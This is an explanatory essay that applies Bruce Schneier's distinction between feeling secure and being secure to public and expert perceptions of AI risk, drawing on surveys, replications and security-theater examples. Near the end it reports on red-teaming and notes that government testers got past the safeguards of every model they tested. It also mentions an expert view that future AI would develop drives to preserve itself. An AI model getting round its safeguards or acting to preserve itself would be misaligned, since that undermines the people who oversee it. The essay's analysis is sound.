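# Bruce Schneier's distinction between feeling secure and being secure, applied to AI risk

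## Feeling, reality and model: what Schneier's distinction says

Bruce Schneier is an American security technologist who became known for his work in cryptography and computer security. Since the early 2000s he has also written for general readers about how people, companies and governments decide what to protect and how much to give up for it.

Over about four years, Schneier developed his argument that security is both a feeling and a reality. He first set it out in *The Psychology of Security*, a draft he sent to his newsletter's readers for comment in February 2007. The finished essay followed in January 2008 in two parts, *The Psychology of Security (Part 1)* and *The Psychology of Security (Part 2)*. In April 2008 the magazine Wired ran a much shorter version, *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*. Schneier added several new elements in an October 2010 talk at TEDxPSU,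 a regional offshoot of the TED conferences. He called the talk *Reconceptualizing Security*, but TED's website lists it as *The security mirage*.

The reality of security is how safe someone actually is, given the probability and severity of the risks and the effect of the countermeasures. The feeling of security is how safe that person feels, which comes from psychological reactions to those risks and countermeasures. Schneier imagines two neighbors in exactly the same situation, one of whom worries most about burglary and the other about identity theft. Because their circumstances are the same, the difference must be psychological. People can feel safer than they are, which Schneier calls a false sense of security, or less safe than they are, which he calls a false sense of insecurity. Both errors matter because, on his account, people mostly act on how safe they feel.

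### The trade-off and five ways to misjudge it

Every gain in security requires giving something up, such as money, time, convenience or liberty. Schneier calls this a security trade-off, and he thinks people should ask whether a measure is worth the trade-off, not only whether it works. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a reporter asked him how to prevent anything like them from ever happening again. Schneier answered that it was easy: ground all the aircraft. That would work, and the United States did it briefly, but nobody would accept life without air travel for long. Similarly, most people in peaceful countries are right not to wear bulletproof vests, even though the vests stop bullets.

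Schneier lists five points at which someone's perception of a trade-off can part from the facts:

1. how severe the risk is;
2. how probable it is;
3. how much the countermeasure costs;
4. how well the countermeasure works;
5. how unlike risks and costs compare with one another.

Suppose a house has a 2% chance of a burglary in any year, and a burglary costs the owner $5,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5,000, or $100 a year. An alarm that halves the risk saves an expected $50 a year, so it is a bad buy at $100 a year. But if the owner feels that the risk is 10%, the expected loss seems to be $500 a year and the same alarm seems to save $250, so $100 looks like a bargain even though the actual risk is still 2%.

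The alarm pays for itself only if the yearly risk is above 4%, because half of 4% of $5,000 is $100. An owner who put the risk at 3% would also be wrong, but would still decide correctly. So a gap between feeling and reality does harm when it changes someone's decision, and even a large gap may do none if the felt and actual risks are both above or both below the break-even point.

Many such errors come from ignorance, and these interest Schneier less than the errors of people who have the facts. He wants to know why someone who knows that cars kill 40,000 Americans a year, and airplanes only hundreds of people worldwide, is still more afraid of flying. At the end of the essay he concedes that errors about how well a countermeasure works always come from missing information, so his psychology has to explain errors on the other four points.

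### Where the feeling comes from

Schneier's general answer is evolutionary. A rabbit that sees a fox must choose whether to keep eating or run, and rabbits that choose badly starve or get eaten. Humans descend from animals that chose well, but our ancestors made those choices in small family groups in East Africa 100,000 years ago. People still judge risks with heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually give a good answer quickly but fail in predictable ways. Schneier adds that the brain's amygdala reacts to danger at once, while the neocortex reasons slowly and has trouble overriding it. Much of the evolutionary story is conjecture, as he acknowledges in places with the word "presumably", but the experiments he cites do not depend on it.

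Before describing the experiments, Schneier gives a table of the kinds of risk that people exaggerate and the kinds they play down. Some of its rows appear below with examples, which are either his own or come from *Risk* (2002), a book by David Ropeik and George Gray that he draws on heavily.

| People exaggerate risks that are | People downplay risks that are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| rare and spectacular | common and ordinary | flying, compared with driving |
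| new | familiar | New Yorkers feared West Nile virus in 1999 and had largely stopped by 2001, though it still made people ill |
| outside their control | chosen | smokers who worry about asbestos at work |
| man-made | natural | radiation from nuclear waste, compared with sunlight |
| attached to a name or face | anonymous | Osama bin Laden |
| immediate | slow and long-term | climate change, on the downplayed side |
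| without any benefit | tied to something they want | living in San Francisco despite earthquakes |

Some rows of the table describe how much people mind a risk, which is different from how likely they think it is. Someone who accepts the risk of earthquakes for a job in San Francisco may judge the odds correctly. Psychologists of risk keep the two apart. *What makes risk acceptable?*, which repeats a 1978 study by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, treats the perceived size of a risk and its acceptability as separate things to explain. A single risk can also fit both columns of the table if it is new and man-made but slow and tied to benefits. Because the table doesn't weight these traits, it can explain either reaction after the fact. Schneier partly recognizes this problem. He remarks that results in the field sometimes seem to contradict one another, and wishes for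 studies of what happens when heuristics conflict.

Schneier thinks the availability heuristic explains most of the table. People who use it judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In the standard demonstration, experimenters asked whether K is more often the first or third letter of an English word. Nearly 70% of people said the first, though almost twice as many words have K in third place. Words that begin with K are easier to think of. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records a successful repeat in 2016 with about 2,900 participants, who again judged letters to be more frequent at the start of words.

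The availability heuristic misleads people when something other than frequency makes an event memorable. News constantly makes rare events memorable, since reporters cover what is unusual. Schneier told his audience that the heuristic works "until you invent newspapers." It can also make people fear a risk too little. Schneier describes an experiment in which people read about a fictional disease and then imagined having it for three weeks. Imagining the disease made them think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

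A related shortcut is to judge probability by resemblance. Experimenters described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and had joined antinuclear protests. When asked to rank statements about her present life by probability, 89% of people ranked "bank teller active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". This is an error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail cannot make a description more probable, but it can make it more convincing. Later research suggests that the effect varies with how the question is asked, so the 89% should not be treated as a fixed rate.

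Schneier sees the same error in the appeal of what he calls movie-plot threats, which are scenarios specific enough to come from a film. A plot with a named target, weapon and method feels more likely than "some attack, somewhere", even though it is only one of the many attacks that phrase covers. A government that defends against the plot may remain vulnerable to the others. People who judge by resemblance also tend to neglect the base rate, which is how common something is in the relevant population. Participants who read a description of a man who sounded like an engineer gave the same odds that he was one whether engineers made up 70% of the group or 30%. Schneier applies this to the use of face scanning or data mining to find terrorists. Terrorists are so rare that even an accurate test will flag far more innocent people than guilty ones.

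Schneier's evidence about losses comes from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. As he tells it, one group chose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. Another group chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000, and 70% took the risk.

This account omits the money that people in the original questions first imagined receiving, which was 1,000 before the choice between gains and 2,000 before the choice between losses. With those sums included, both groups chose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and having an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Most people chose the certain amount when the experimenters described the outcomes as gains, and the gamble when they described them as losses.

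Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. The contrast between these two questions appeared in every country, as did most of the others, although 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest finding, which held in 73% of the tests, was the reflection effect, the reversal of preferences when gains turn into losses with no money handed over first. Schneier's description of the experiment fits this weaker effect, but the version Kahneman and Tversky ran is among those that replicated more reliably.

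Prospect theory's implications for security are less clear than Schneier makes them sound. Paying for protection means accepting a small certain loss to avoid a larger uncertain one, so he infers that people will often prefer to gamble, though he admits that he has found no research on whether they treat security as they treat money. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which Schneier's summary does not mention. That makes people more inclined to overpay for protection against rare events, so prospect theory alone does not predict whether the homeowner will buy the alarm.

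Under the affect heuristic, people judge a risk by the general good or bad feeling its source evokes. Schneier chose poor evidence for this. He describes an experiment in which a happy, frowning or neutral face appeared for ten milliseconds before a Chinese character. Participants preferred the characters that followed happy faces, though they did not remember seeing any face.

Attempts to get this kind of result again have mostly gone badly. None of those that follow repeats the exact experiment he cites, but they use the same idea:

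- Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck (1996), in *The affective primacy hypothesis*, found nothing when the faces appeared for 4 milliseconds and an effect only from 30 milliseconds up, with just ten students in each group.
- Russ, in *Is Affective Priming Possible?*, tried exposures from 12.5 to 44 milliseconds on Edinburgh students and found no effect when they could not recognize the expression.
- *No evidence for subliminal affective priming with emotional facial expression primes* (2011) gives its result in its title.

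*Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), a statistical critique on the researcher's blog Replication Index, re-examines the best-known study of this type, from 1993. The study's first experiment had 32 participants, and its four key comparisons were all just barely significant, which the blogger finds too lucky to trust. Some experimenters have since reported effects at 20 to 60 milliseconds from stimuli that participants said they had not seen, so the question is open, but the evidence from flashed faces is too uncertain to support an argument.

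*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic et al., 2022) provides separate evidence for the affect heuristic. It repeated an experiment in which people read that a technology had high or low risks, or high or low benefits, and then judged whichever quality they had not read about. In two large studies covering three technologies, people who thought the risks were high tended to think the benefits were low, and vice versa. One part of the original result did not replicate, because telling people that the benefits were low did not make them think the risks were higher.

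### When feeling and reality converge

Schneier says that people's feeling of security roughly matches reality most of the time. According to the Wired essay, this requires enough good and bad examples for people to draw a conclusion from, and not too much emotion clouding the issue. Society soon learns whether a new kind of burglar alarm works, because burglaries are common and someone counts them. But if there were no terrorist attacks before a national antiterrorism system was introduced and none after, nobody can tell whether it had any effect.

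The word "society" is important there. At a 2% yearly risk, the hypothetical homeowner would suffer one burglary in 50 years on average, or one in 100 years with the alarm, and no one lives in a house long enough to notice the difference. So even in Schneier's easy case, feeling converges with reality only if someone collects examples across many houses and the homeowner trusts the result. Schneier similarly says that few people understand cancer, but that people still make reasonable decisions about it by relying on experts.

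When customers don't notice how secure they really are, sellers can make them safer and hope they see the improvement, or only make them feel safer and hope they don't notice the difference. This is how Schneier explains security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them.

### Model and agenda

By 2010 Schneier had added a third element, the model, between feeling and reality. A model is a reasoned picture of a risk that people usually learn from others and that can override the feeling. Schneier points out that nobody has an intuition about germs. People wash their hands because they have learned a theory of disease, which scientists could not have had before the microscope. His other example is a tracker he met on safari in South Africa, who knew which animals to run from and when to climb a tree. Schneier says he would have died there in a day,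 as the tracker would have in New York.

People can stop noticing a model that agrees with their feelings. A century ago some people were afraid to press a doorbell because there was electricity in it, and now people change light bulbs without a thought. A model that conflicts with their feelings is hard to adopt, and people dismiss evidence against the model they already have. The argument over smoking took 40 years, and Schneier calls that an easy one. Models that span 80 years, as with climate change, are even harder to adopt.

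People get their models from others, so it matters who supplies them. An agenda is the interest that leads a company, politician or movement to push one model or feeling of a risk over another. Schneier had applied the word in 2008 to people who stir up fear for their own gain. In the talk he extended it to everyone with a stake in a security decision, including an industry that plays down a risk, as tobacco companies did. He also called his view of security relativistic, because the right trade-off depends on who is making it.

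When feeling and reality differ, Schneier sees two remedies. One is to work on people's feelings directly, which he calls manipulation, though it sometimes works. The other is to correct the model, which he thinks is more honest. Near the end of the talk, he retracts his earlier claim that reality does not change, saying that in a technological world it changes all the time. Feeling lags behind the model, the model lags behind reality, and "they might never catch up." This also weakens his first condition for convergence, because last year's examples are a guide to this year's risk only if the risk has stayed much the same.

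### Grigg's objection

The most useful early criticism came ten days after the draft, from Ian Grigg, who writes about the security of payment systems. He recommended the essay on his blog, Financial Cryptography, but in *Feelings about Security* (2007) he rejected its opening claim that the reality of security is mathematical. He argued that mathematics is just another model, because people who calculate a risk fill in what the limited facts leave out, as they do when they rely on a gut feeling, and neither result is the reality.

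Grigg is right about this, and Schneier kept the sentence unchanged in his January 2008 essay. He does better in his 2010 talk, where he treats reality as the outside world and a model as a representation of it, limited by science and by bias. A burglary calculation is therefore a model. The distinction between feeling and reality still holds, but anyone who says that other people's fear is exaggerated is comparing that fear with a model, and has to show that the model is good. This is fairly easy for burglary and harder for risks with few or no statistics.

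Grigg also objected to Schneier's appeal to insurance companies, which calculate such risks every day. He said insurers measure their own profit, not the customer's security. He is partly right. An insurer that misjudges how often burglars strike will lose money, so its estimate of the probability deserves some trust. But it doesn't know how bad a burglary would be for a particular person. In the example above, an owner who would pay another $5,000 to be spared the fright and the loss of family keepsakes has $10,000 at stake. For that owner the alarm exactly breaks even, though the probability of a burglary is still 2%. Part of the "reality" of a trade-off is thus a valuation that only the person concerned can supply, which fits Schneier's later remark that security depends on the observer.

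Grigg's last complaint was about using psychology to explain odd security decisions. People may make them because they lack information, because their peers do the same, or because they fear blame. An official who buys a useless system to protect his job has made a sound trade-off for himself at the public's expense. Grigg wrote that "irrationality" is economists' code for "our models don't explain it, yet."

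This does not affect the laboratory results, because participants in the letter K experiment had no job at stake, but it weakens Schneier's inference from public spending. He asks why the United States spent tens of billions of dollars a year on defense against terrorism when the Food and Drug Administration's entire budget was $1.9 billion and food poisoning killed 5,000 people a year. He attributes the difference to how brains work. Voters' fears may well be part of the cause, but so may officials' fear of blame, and the experiments cannot distinguish between the two.

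## Do perceptions of AI risk track the actual risk?

Psychology seems to offer a shortcut in arguments about AI. If people misjudge risks in predictable ways, anyone who knows those ways should be able to tell whether the public fears AI too much or too little. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People judge risks with heuristics that fail in predictable ways.
2. AI has the traits that make those heuristics fail in a particular direction.
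3. So people's perception of AI risk is wrong in that direction.

The experiments in the previous section support the first premise well enough. Schneier's table of exaggerated and downplayed risks is one way to check the second.

### AI in Schneier's table

AI has traits from both columns of the table. The percentages below come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*, a February 2026 survey of 5,119 U.S. adults.

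| Trait | How AI fits it | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| new and uncertain | ChatGPT appeared only in 2022, and experts disagree about what later systems will do | exaggerate |
| man-made | companies build it on purpose | exaggerate |
| much discussed | it is constantly in the news | exaggerate |
| outside people's control | 67% have little or no confidence that the government can regulate it effectively | exaggerate |
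| diffuse and gradual | job losses, for example, may spread over many years | downplay |
| familiar | 49% use chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 | downplay |
| useful | 30% say chatbots help their productivity, and 5% say they hurt it | downplay |
| affecting others | 40% expect a negative effect on society, but only 31% on themselves | downplay |

Schneier's table doesn't weight its rows, so these rows can't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI risk overall. "AI risk" also covers many different risks, and each would have to be compared with the table separately. A phone scam with a cloned voice is common and has an identifiable victim, while human extinction is spectacular and has never happened.

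The table's row on familiarity implies that people worry less about a risk as they get used to it, which we can roughly test. Fear of West Nile virus faded within two years, but worry about AI has grown. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Among adults under 30 the share rose from 31% to 55%, even though Americans under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT. Familiarity may not calm people as the table implies, or AI may have given them more to worry about, since it changed far more in five years than the virus did in two. We would need to know the actual risk to choose between these explanations, and the argument was supposed to help us determine that risk.

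### The same psychology, the opposite conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned about advanced AI. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) drew on much of the same research as Schneier's essay, finished that same year, to argue that people are likely to underestimate the largest catastrophes.

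His first reason is the availability heuristic. Nobody has lived through a human extinction, so it is hard to call one to mind. He compares this with flooding. Many people on flood plains refuse insurance even when it is heavily subsidized, and they seem to prepare only for floods no worse than those they have lived through. Dams and levees made floods less frequent but gave people a false sense of security, as Schneier uses the term. People took fewer precautions, and average yearly damage rose.

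Yudkowsky's second reason is that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Extinction could happen in many ways, including ways nobody has thought of, so he expects people to underestimate its probability. People also overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen. Seven independent safeguards that each work 90% of the time will all work only about 48% of the time. Yudkowsky adds that detail makes a reassurance more convincing, just as it does a movie-plot threat.

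People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number at stake. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, people would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He uses himself as an example of the affect heuristic. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and he felt "not the least anxiety" about it until he studied it in detail.

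Yudkowsky admits that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of extinction risks when he wrote, so his extrapolation from floods and birds to extinction is conjecture. An opposing extrapolation from shark attacks to AI would be conjecture too. He also notes that people treat films as evidence, a bias that could inflate fear of AI. The two writers don't contradict each other, because the availability heuristic makes people overrate risks they have often seen reported and underrate those that have never happened, and AI involves both kinds.

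### Why explaining a fear does not refute it

Suppose the homeowner from the earlier example puts the yearly risk of burglary at 10% because burglars broke into a neighbor's house last month. The availability heuristic explains the estimate, but the crime figures show that it is wrong, since they put the risk at 2%. On a street where the true risk was 10%, the same careless reasoning would have led the owner to the right number.

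Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning that anyone who accuses others of a psychological error should first show that those people have the facts wrong: "if there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?"

If someone would feel the same fear of AI whether or not a danger existed, the fear is not evidence of danger, and knowing its cause is a good reason to set it aside. But this leaves open how large the danger is. The same reasoning applies to people who feel safe. Someone who is calm about AI because no AI system has yet killed a million people is relying on what comes easily to mind just as much as someone whose fear comes from films about robots.

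### A risk without a base rate

The third step of the argument compares perception with the actual risk, which requires a good model of that risk. AI catastrophe has no base rate, because only one society has tried to build very capable AI and its attempt is still under way. Schneier's first condition for convergence, having enough examples to learn from, therefore fails for the outcome that matters most.

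People use expert opinion as a substitute for the actual risk, but expert opinion varies widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher estimates.

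The largest recent exercise is a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. These experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate fell to about 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

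In these estimates, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high combined chance of catastrophe from the 18 risks, because the experts did not estimate one and the outcomes are probably correlated. Treating the risks as independent would give a chance of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, that one or more of them leads to catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths instead of one million produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

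Experts can also be badly overconfident. Yudkowsky describes a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the seven ranges contained it. Engineers can check such predictions by building an embankment until it fails, but nobody has been able to check a forecast of AI catastrophe that way.

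*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on the sources of this disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off. The other saw future AI as an agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. At least a fifth therefore agreed with both statements, so the split was not simply between worried and unworried people.

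Respondents who knew less about AI safety research tended to worry less. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas.

The evidence that skeptics doubt AI risk because they haven't heard the arguments is weak. The correlation between knowing this AI safety term and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Reading a passage about the dangers barely changed anyone's mind, which would be surprising if skeptics were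 just unfamiliar with the arguments. The most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could argue that their worry comes from a lack of knowledge.

The clusters show that much of the dispute comes from experts holding different models, in Schneier's sense. Two equally calm experts with the same facts can reach very different probabilities because one pictures AI as a tool and the other as an agent, so correcting for fear would not bring their estimates together.

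### Risk is more than a death count

Even if people agreed on how many deaths to expect from AI, some of their disagreement about its risk would remain. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described a study in which several groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students put nuclear power first, and experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings followed yearly deaths closely. Ordinary people could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but when judging risk they also considered whether a technology could kill many people at once, whether those exposed had any choice, and what it might do to future generations. Slovic argued that these are legitimate concerns that experts' assessments usually leave out.

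Many worries about AI don't depend on how likely a catastrophe is. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly. Someone may think so because a few companies are changing everyone's lives without asking. That person would still object if AI killed no one, so showing that catastrophe is unlikely doesn't address the objection.

Slovic's argument has limits, though. In Pew's June survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a forecast whose accuracy doesn't depend on people's values. Experts' scales also contain value judgments. Saeri and colleagues rank a worldwide collapse of democracy alongside a million deaths, and they acknowledge that such equivalences may not hold.

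### When to worry about the news

Schneier's best-known practical advice also depends on a base rate. In *Virginia Tech Lesson*, written after the mass shooting there, Schneier (2007) said he tells people that "if it's in the news, don't worry about it." He reasoned that news covers rare events, so people should worry instead about things so common that reporters ignore them, such as car crashes and domestic violence.

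The advice relies on rare events staying rare, which is a reasonable assumption for school shootings or shark attacks if their frequency changes slowly. It would have been bad advice in January 2020, when the new coronavirus was in the news but had infected very few people. It also doesn't cover events that are missing from the news because they have never happened.

AI is changing too fast for last year's record to be a safe guide. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was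 about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

METR's figure measures what models can do, and harm may not also grow tenfold, since safeguards may improve and most long tasks are harmless. But a quiet year with models that could manage an hour's work is weak evidence about models that can manage several days' work. Schneier's other advice in the same essay is sounder. He recommends looking for what many rare events have in common and defending against that, which doesn't require knowing how often each will occur.

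### What surveys and experiments have found

Pew has also compared the public with AI experts. In a 2024 survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that, in the same comparison, 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI.

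That gap doesn't measure how wrong the public is, because neither question was about how likely any harm was. An expert can expect AI to do good on balance and still give extinction a 5% chance, the median researcher's estimate in 2023. Experts also tend to have careers in AI, and people downplay risks tied to something they want.

Another way to study perception is to see which worries go together. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, used answers that 5,255 U.S. adults gave Pew in August 2024. They sorted people statistically by nine questions about AI and named the four resulting groups:

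- Concerned Pragmatists (42.8%) were mostly "very concerned" about each problem.
- Extreme Alarm (29.1%) were mostly "extremely concerned".
- Moderate Skeptics (17.5%) were mostly "somewhat concerned".
- AI Ambivalent (10.6%) had no typical level of concern and trusted AI most.

The two most worried groups also saw speeding, drunk driving and other road hazards as more serious. On a three-point scale where lower means more serious, the Extreme Alarm group rated drivers' cellphone use 1.19 on average, compared with 1.45 for the AI Ambivalent group. Rafe and colleagues conclude that a general outlook shapes how people see both kinds of risk. Some of the pattern may also come from people who tend to pick the strongest answer on any questionnaire.

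If they are right, part of people's worry about AI isn't a response to AI, but that doesn't make the worriers wrong. Schneier often complains that people take driving too lightly, and by that measure the group most alarmed about AI judges the risk of cars better. The name "Extreme Alarm" also suggests a fear of catastrophe, which the survey didn't ask about. Its questions covered biased decisions, impersonation, misuse of personal data, false information, lost human contact and lost jobs.

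Greg Kestin and Nate Soares studied how one evening of argument changed people's estimates of AI risk. In March 2026 Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if development went largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

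| How much people had heard before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who had heard the least about the subject changed their views the most, which fits Schneier's claim that people learn their models from others. This doesn't show whether their views became more accurate. The speaker co-wrote the study, the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group or follow-up. The drop among experts comes from two people. Experts' views may have changed little because they already knew the arguments, or because they were attached to their views.

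Some critics worry instead that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present effects or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried participants more throughout. Legislators' time and research budgets are more limited than people's capacity for concern, and the experiments did not test how those are divided.

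### President Trump's statements

Official perception is harder to study, because officials seldom fill in questionnaires and always have an audience. US President Donald Trump's statements in the fall of 2026 are an example of the difficulty. On September 14, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, September 2026). On October 4, he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

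Officials' statements about a risk can change much faster than the risk does. Trump's statements went from treating the danger as imaginary to treating it as worth a task force in under three weeks, but the danger itself did not change that much. Even at METR's rate, time horizons grow by only about 14% in that time. The shift doesn't show that his later statements were more accurate or that his beliefs changed. The statements may not even conflict, since someone could dismiss extinction, want a task force to deal with foreign rivals and oppose strict rules on American companies. A president also has an agenda when speaking to voters, companies and other governments. How much money, speed or commercial advantage a government gives up for protection would be better evidence of how seriously it takes the risk, though officials sometimes make these sacrifices mainly to avoid blame.

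## Security theater and AI safeguards

Schneier says in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, an archive of his blog posts, that he coined the term "security theater" in 2003 for measures that reassure people but do little or nothing to protect them. That same year he published *Beyond Fear*, a general reader's guide to judging security measures.

A guard checking photo IDs in an office lobby is the plainest example of security theater. *A Tax on the Honest*, a review of the book, explains that even underage drinkers can get fake IDs, and that a guard busy checking cards may miss something more important. Schneier (2009) added in *Beyond Security Theater* that nobody had ever explained why having a photo ID makes a visitor harmless.

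### Who supplies it, and why

Politicians, like sellers, gain from making people feel safe. Schneier argues that the best defenses against terrorism, such as investigation and emergency response, are largely invisible and so do little to help politicians get re-elected. Police in London used ordinary detective work to catch a group that planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. That work would have succeeded whatever target or weapon the group had chosen. Passengers mostly see the limit on liquids, which defends against one kind of plot.

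In *Rational Astrologies and Security*, a short paper that he posted about in 2025, Schneier and John Kelsey describe how an organization may face a problem with no good solution and still need to convince regulators, customers or a jury that it did all it could. Its measures then make sense for the organization even if they protect nobody else.

### Schneier's partial defense

Schneier argued in *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) that security theater is sometimes worthwhile. When he visited friends in a maternity ward, every baby wore an ankle bracelet that would set off an alarm at the door. The United States had recorded about 233 abductions of newborns in 22 years, or one for every 375,000 births, whereas one baby in 145 died in infancy. Abductions had also fallen sharply, mostly because of hospital education programs. Schneier concluded that the bracelets served mainly to reassure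 mothers when staff took their babies away for tests, and did so cheaply.

His other example is the tamper-resistant packaging that followed the Tylenol poisonings of 1982, when someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller and put them back on store shelves. Schneier considers the packaging easy to defeat. But buyers had become much more afraid than the small remaining risk justified, and the packaging brought their fear more in line with that risk.

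Schneier defends security theater only within limits. It uses money, time and attention and sometimes restricts freedom, and he thinks it is usually a bad trade-off. It cannot replace real protection, and too much of it gives people a false sense of security.

A security measure can be easy to defeat without being theater. Schneier made this point in 2022 about paper COVID-19 vaccine cards, which were easy to forge but still helped because most people complied and many cheats were bad at cheating. He also said that protection against catastrophic attacks, such as the launch of nuclear missiles, should stop every attacker, even if that makes the protection harder to use. AI safeguards have to deal with both petty and catastrophic misuse, so the same safeguard may be good enough for one but not the other.

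### Two questions for any safeguard

These examples suggest asking separately whether a measure changes the risk and whether it changes how safe people feel. An office ID check changes only the feeling, while detective work changes the risk but few people notice.

Defending a measure that only reassures people also requires knowing how large the risk is. Schneier could defend the bracelets because he could look up how rare abductions were. Experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can show that a reassuring measure corrects an excessive fear instead of creating a false sense of security. It is easier to study whether a safeguard changes the risk at all, just as we can test whether a lock slows burglars without knowing how many burglars there are.

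### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or other AI models attack an AI model to find harmful behavior, often before its release. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". They examined six exercises that companies and others had made public, including tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2.

All six exercises found harmful behavior, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. (Anthropic later kept one model, Claude Mythos, from general release.) Examples of the findings were published for only three exercises, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, so they tended to look for whatever was quickest to find.

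Feffer and colleagues concluded that using red-teaming to quiet every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". They criticized the claims companies and officials made for red-teaming more than the practice itself. In every case, the red team found harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

Finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone fixes it or holds the model back, so we need to know whether models have become harder to misuse. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models since late 2023. Its experts found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But in tests of biological misuse, getting past the safeguards of one leading system took about 40 times as much expert effort as for another released six months earlier.

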